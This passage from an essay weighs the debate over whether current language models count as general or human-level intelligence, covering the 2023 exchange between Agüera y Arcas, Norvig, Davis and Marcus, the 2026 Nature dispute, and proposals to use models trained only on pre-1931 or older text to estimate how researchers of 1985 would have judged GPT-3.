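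Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the second claim in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, in October 2023. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Norvig is the textbook author who had come to prefer Kurzweil's forecasts to his own. They grant that models like ChatGPT invent citations and get simple arithmetic wrong, but they compare these models with ENIAC, a 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable but is now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They call the models general because they cover any topic, many tasks, several kinds of input and dozens of languages, and can take on a new task from a description or a few examples.

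They also warn against mistaking fluency for intelligence, since people assume that a grammatical reply comes from an intelligent speaker. They reject any requirement about how a system works. Passing a good test should be enough, and if it isn't, someone should improve the test. Under this rule, the judge in the 1985 experiment would have to ignore the explanation of the method.

Davis and Marcus (2023) replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, accusing them of lowering the bar. They listed things that the models of the time couldn't do reliably, such as counting, multiplying five-digit numbers and following the rules of chess. They also argued that being useful for many purposes doesn't make something a general intelligence, because the web and graphics chips have many uses too. That comparison is weak, since people do the work when they use the web, whereas the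 model itself writes the summary or translates the sentence. The list of failures was fair in 2023, but most were faults that engineers could hope to fix.

The two sides largely agreed about what the models could do, but differed on whether broad but unreliable ability counts. Davis and Norvig were both young AI researchers in the 1980s. In the same month of 2023, when both could ask the same models anything they liked, they reached opposite verdicts. Both had seen the developments since the 1980s, so their verdicts don't show what they would have thought in 1985. But their disagreement makes it hard to believe that their colleagues at that time would have been unanimous.

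### The *Nature* article and its critics

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Around 2010, Belkin, a mathematician of machine learning, had thought that theory ruled out such progress for the foreseeable future. The four informally define human-level intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

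They propose three levels of evidence, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal performance at an international olympiad for school students, such as the one in mathematics, along with doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which almost no one makes. They say that current models have reached the first two levels, and that we would call a person intelligent on much less evidence.

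Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes several of their answers to objections. They answer the complaint that models don't set their own goals by saying that an oracle that only answered questions, but answered them correctly, would still be intelligent. They also reject the complaint that models need far more text than a child, replying that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year. One commenter, Daniel Story, points out that their definition refers to what humans can do, yet they call it biased to judge a machine by human abilities when critics mention physical skills.

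*Nature* published at least two replies. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026) briefly makes an argument that Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus develop in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They say that Chen and colleagues have redefined the term, that it originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that test scores can't establish such competence because developers train systems on similar questions. In a comparison they describe, models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people held back and the models stayed confident.

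Their history begins too late to show what researchers of the 1980s would have thought. The formal definition they cite is from 2007. In 1997, the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. GPT-3 clearly fails that definition. The models of 2026 meet the requirement to reason with general knowledge much better than the requirement to be usable in essentially any operation.

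The other reply, from Vannacci (2026) in *AI and the human mind*, is that engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting text. He thinks this explains what the models do without any appeal to intelligence. But knowing how a system learned doesn't explain how it solved a particular problem. As Bergen says in Johnson's article, we have built capable systems and "do not understand why we were successful". And if a known mechanism ruled out intelligence, a complete explanation of the brain would mean that people aren't intelligent either.

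The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the argument more carefully in the comments at Daily Nous. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if they knew that many people had spent years making objects that look like fruit. Similarly, good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence in a human being but weaker evidence in a machine trained to produce it. This doesn't prove that the machine is unintelligent, but it supports Davis's view that a fair demonstration in 1985 would have to include the method.

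Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) objects that nobody can settle the question without first defining intelligence. The organiser of the 1985 experiment can avoid this problem by letting judges use their own definitions and recording them.

### Meeting a standard and getting the verdict

Settling these disputes over whether current systems meet some standard wouldn't show what a judge in 1985 would have concluded, because people don't always apply the standards they have published. Hofstadter had said that beating the best chess players would take general intelligence, but when Deep Blue did it, he decided that he had been wrong about chess. Some people who used ELIZA believed that it understood them, even though it met no serious standard.

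A researcher who called language "AI-complete" in 1991 was stating a belief about what would be hard. Shown a fluent program, they could have accepted that it was intelligent, said that this wasn't the language problem they had meant, or given up the belief. The 1991 statement doesn't show which they would have chosen, so old definitions are limited evidence of how researchers would have judged modern systems. The precedents suggest that many would have given up the belief once they saw how the program worked and what mistakes it made, but few of them had ever seen a program that was good at so many things.

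### If the terminal ran a system from 2026

Newer systems weaken Davis's argument, which depends on a judge finding failures quickly, because questions about fried eggs and travelling bridges seldom expose current models. In the 2025 San Diego experiment, people who questioned GPT-4.5 and a real person for five minutes usually took the model for the human when it was told to play a persona. A judge would also see programs that write and correct software after a single request, which no researcher of 1985 could have mistaken for a scripted trick.

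Models from 2025 still miscounted legs in doctored pictures and struggled with simple visual puzzles, but such failures are less obvious than GPT-3's. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also list unjustified confidence, dependence on people to set up and check the work, and difficulty with long chains of reasoning. They wrote in early 2026, and developers have since released stronger models, so the difficulty with long reasoning in particular should not count as a fixed limit. A judge who had only one afternoon with a model might easily miss all of these failures.

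In the invented example, suppose the judge finds only mistakes that a generally intelligent program would have a 20% chance of making, instead of 1%. Her odds fall by a factor of four instead of eighty, ending at 25 to 1 (96%) if she doesn't know the method and 1 to 2 (33%) if she does. Full disclosure brought her to 2% for GPT-3, so the friends' claim is much more plausible for the systems of 2026 than for the ones they were discussing.

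Some researchers of the period would probably still say that these systems are not near human level. A roboticist of Brooks's school would want to see the machine cross a room and pick something up. Others would have accepted the lack of a body and of independent goals, since the machine in Turing's game only answers questions and expert systems waited for their users. It would also have seemed stranger in 1985 than it does now to call a machine "near human level" if it solves olympiad problems but miscounts the legs in a picture, because people expected those abilities to arrive in the opposite order.

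### Asking a model that stops in the past

Since 2025, researchers have been training language models only on text from before a chosen date, partly because such text doesn't reveal what happened later. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe one of the largest, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion fragments of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model about half that size with an earlier cut-off. Researchers might be able to train another on text up to 1985 and ask it about GPT-3.

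*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that prompting leading models to write as people of an earlier time produced convincing results. Further training on about 200 passages from the period cost $29.50 and brought the style much closer, but human readers could still tell the output from real texts. Only a model trained from scratch on old text is sure to be free of later knowledge, and the one in that experiment was small and less fluent.

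Even when a model is trained from scratch, later influences are hard to keep out. Levine and colleagues wrote a filter to remove documents with later material, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts typically get in through editors' introductions and wrongly dated files. The team also used a modern model, Claude, to teach talkie to converse, by grading its answers and holding practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version wrote in bulleted lists.

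A model trained only on text from before a cut-off date also doesn't reliably answer as of that date. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current president and sometimes James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. A model with a 1985 cut-off might similarly mix the confidence of 1965 with the caution of 1975, giving an answer that doesn't match the views of any actual year. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026), talkie's answers describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways and cast doubt on a second world war. Many people in 1930 did fear another war, so these answers are a poor guide to what people thought then.

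In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people chat with either talkie or GPT-5.5, then predict whether the model would call various situations good or bad. Those who chatted with talkie became less inclined to believe that people in the past were more moral than people today. The researchers were measuring the effect on participants, and they state that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of its period believed. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* describes more ambitious teams in Mannheim and Zurich who want to reconstruct the beliefs of past populations.

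AI researchers pose an additional problem, because a model can learn only from what people wrote down. The typical researcher of 1985 published no opinion about fluent machines, so a model would learn from novelists and from people who liked to make predictions.

A more modest use looks feasible. Levine and colleagues measured how poorly talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, in bits per byte, the same kind of score as in the text-prediction tests. Scores were higher for events after the cut-off, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers could use the same measure on a model whose training text stops in 1990, to compare "a program wrote a news story after people gave it rules of grammar and facts" with "a program wrote a news story after it learned to predict the next word". If the second scored much higher, that would fit Davis's claim that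 the method would have astonished him more than the result. The sentences would need very careful wording, because an unfamiliar phrase raises the score whatever it describes.

Nobody seems to have tried this. Suitable text is harder to obtain than it was for talkie, whose makers chose a 1930 cut-off because American copyright has expired on everything older. But models with later cut-offs exist. He, Lv and colleagues built a series so that finance researchers can test trading strategies on models that have no information about later prices. The earliest model's training data stops at the end of 1999.

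The 1997 speech survey could serve as a test of any such model. Its results weren't published until 2005, so text from before the workshop can't contain them. Researchers could train a model on text up to the end of 1996, have it predict the twelve dates, and compare its predictions with the answers on the 81 forms. If it couldn't roughly reproduce what those people expected of dictation and telephone menus, its assessment of GPT-3 would be very weak evidence.
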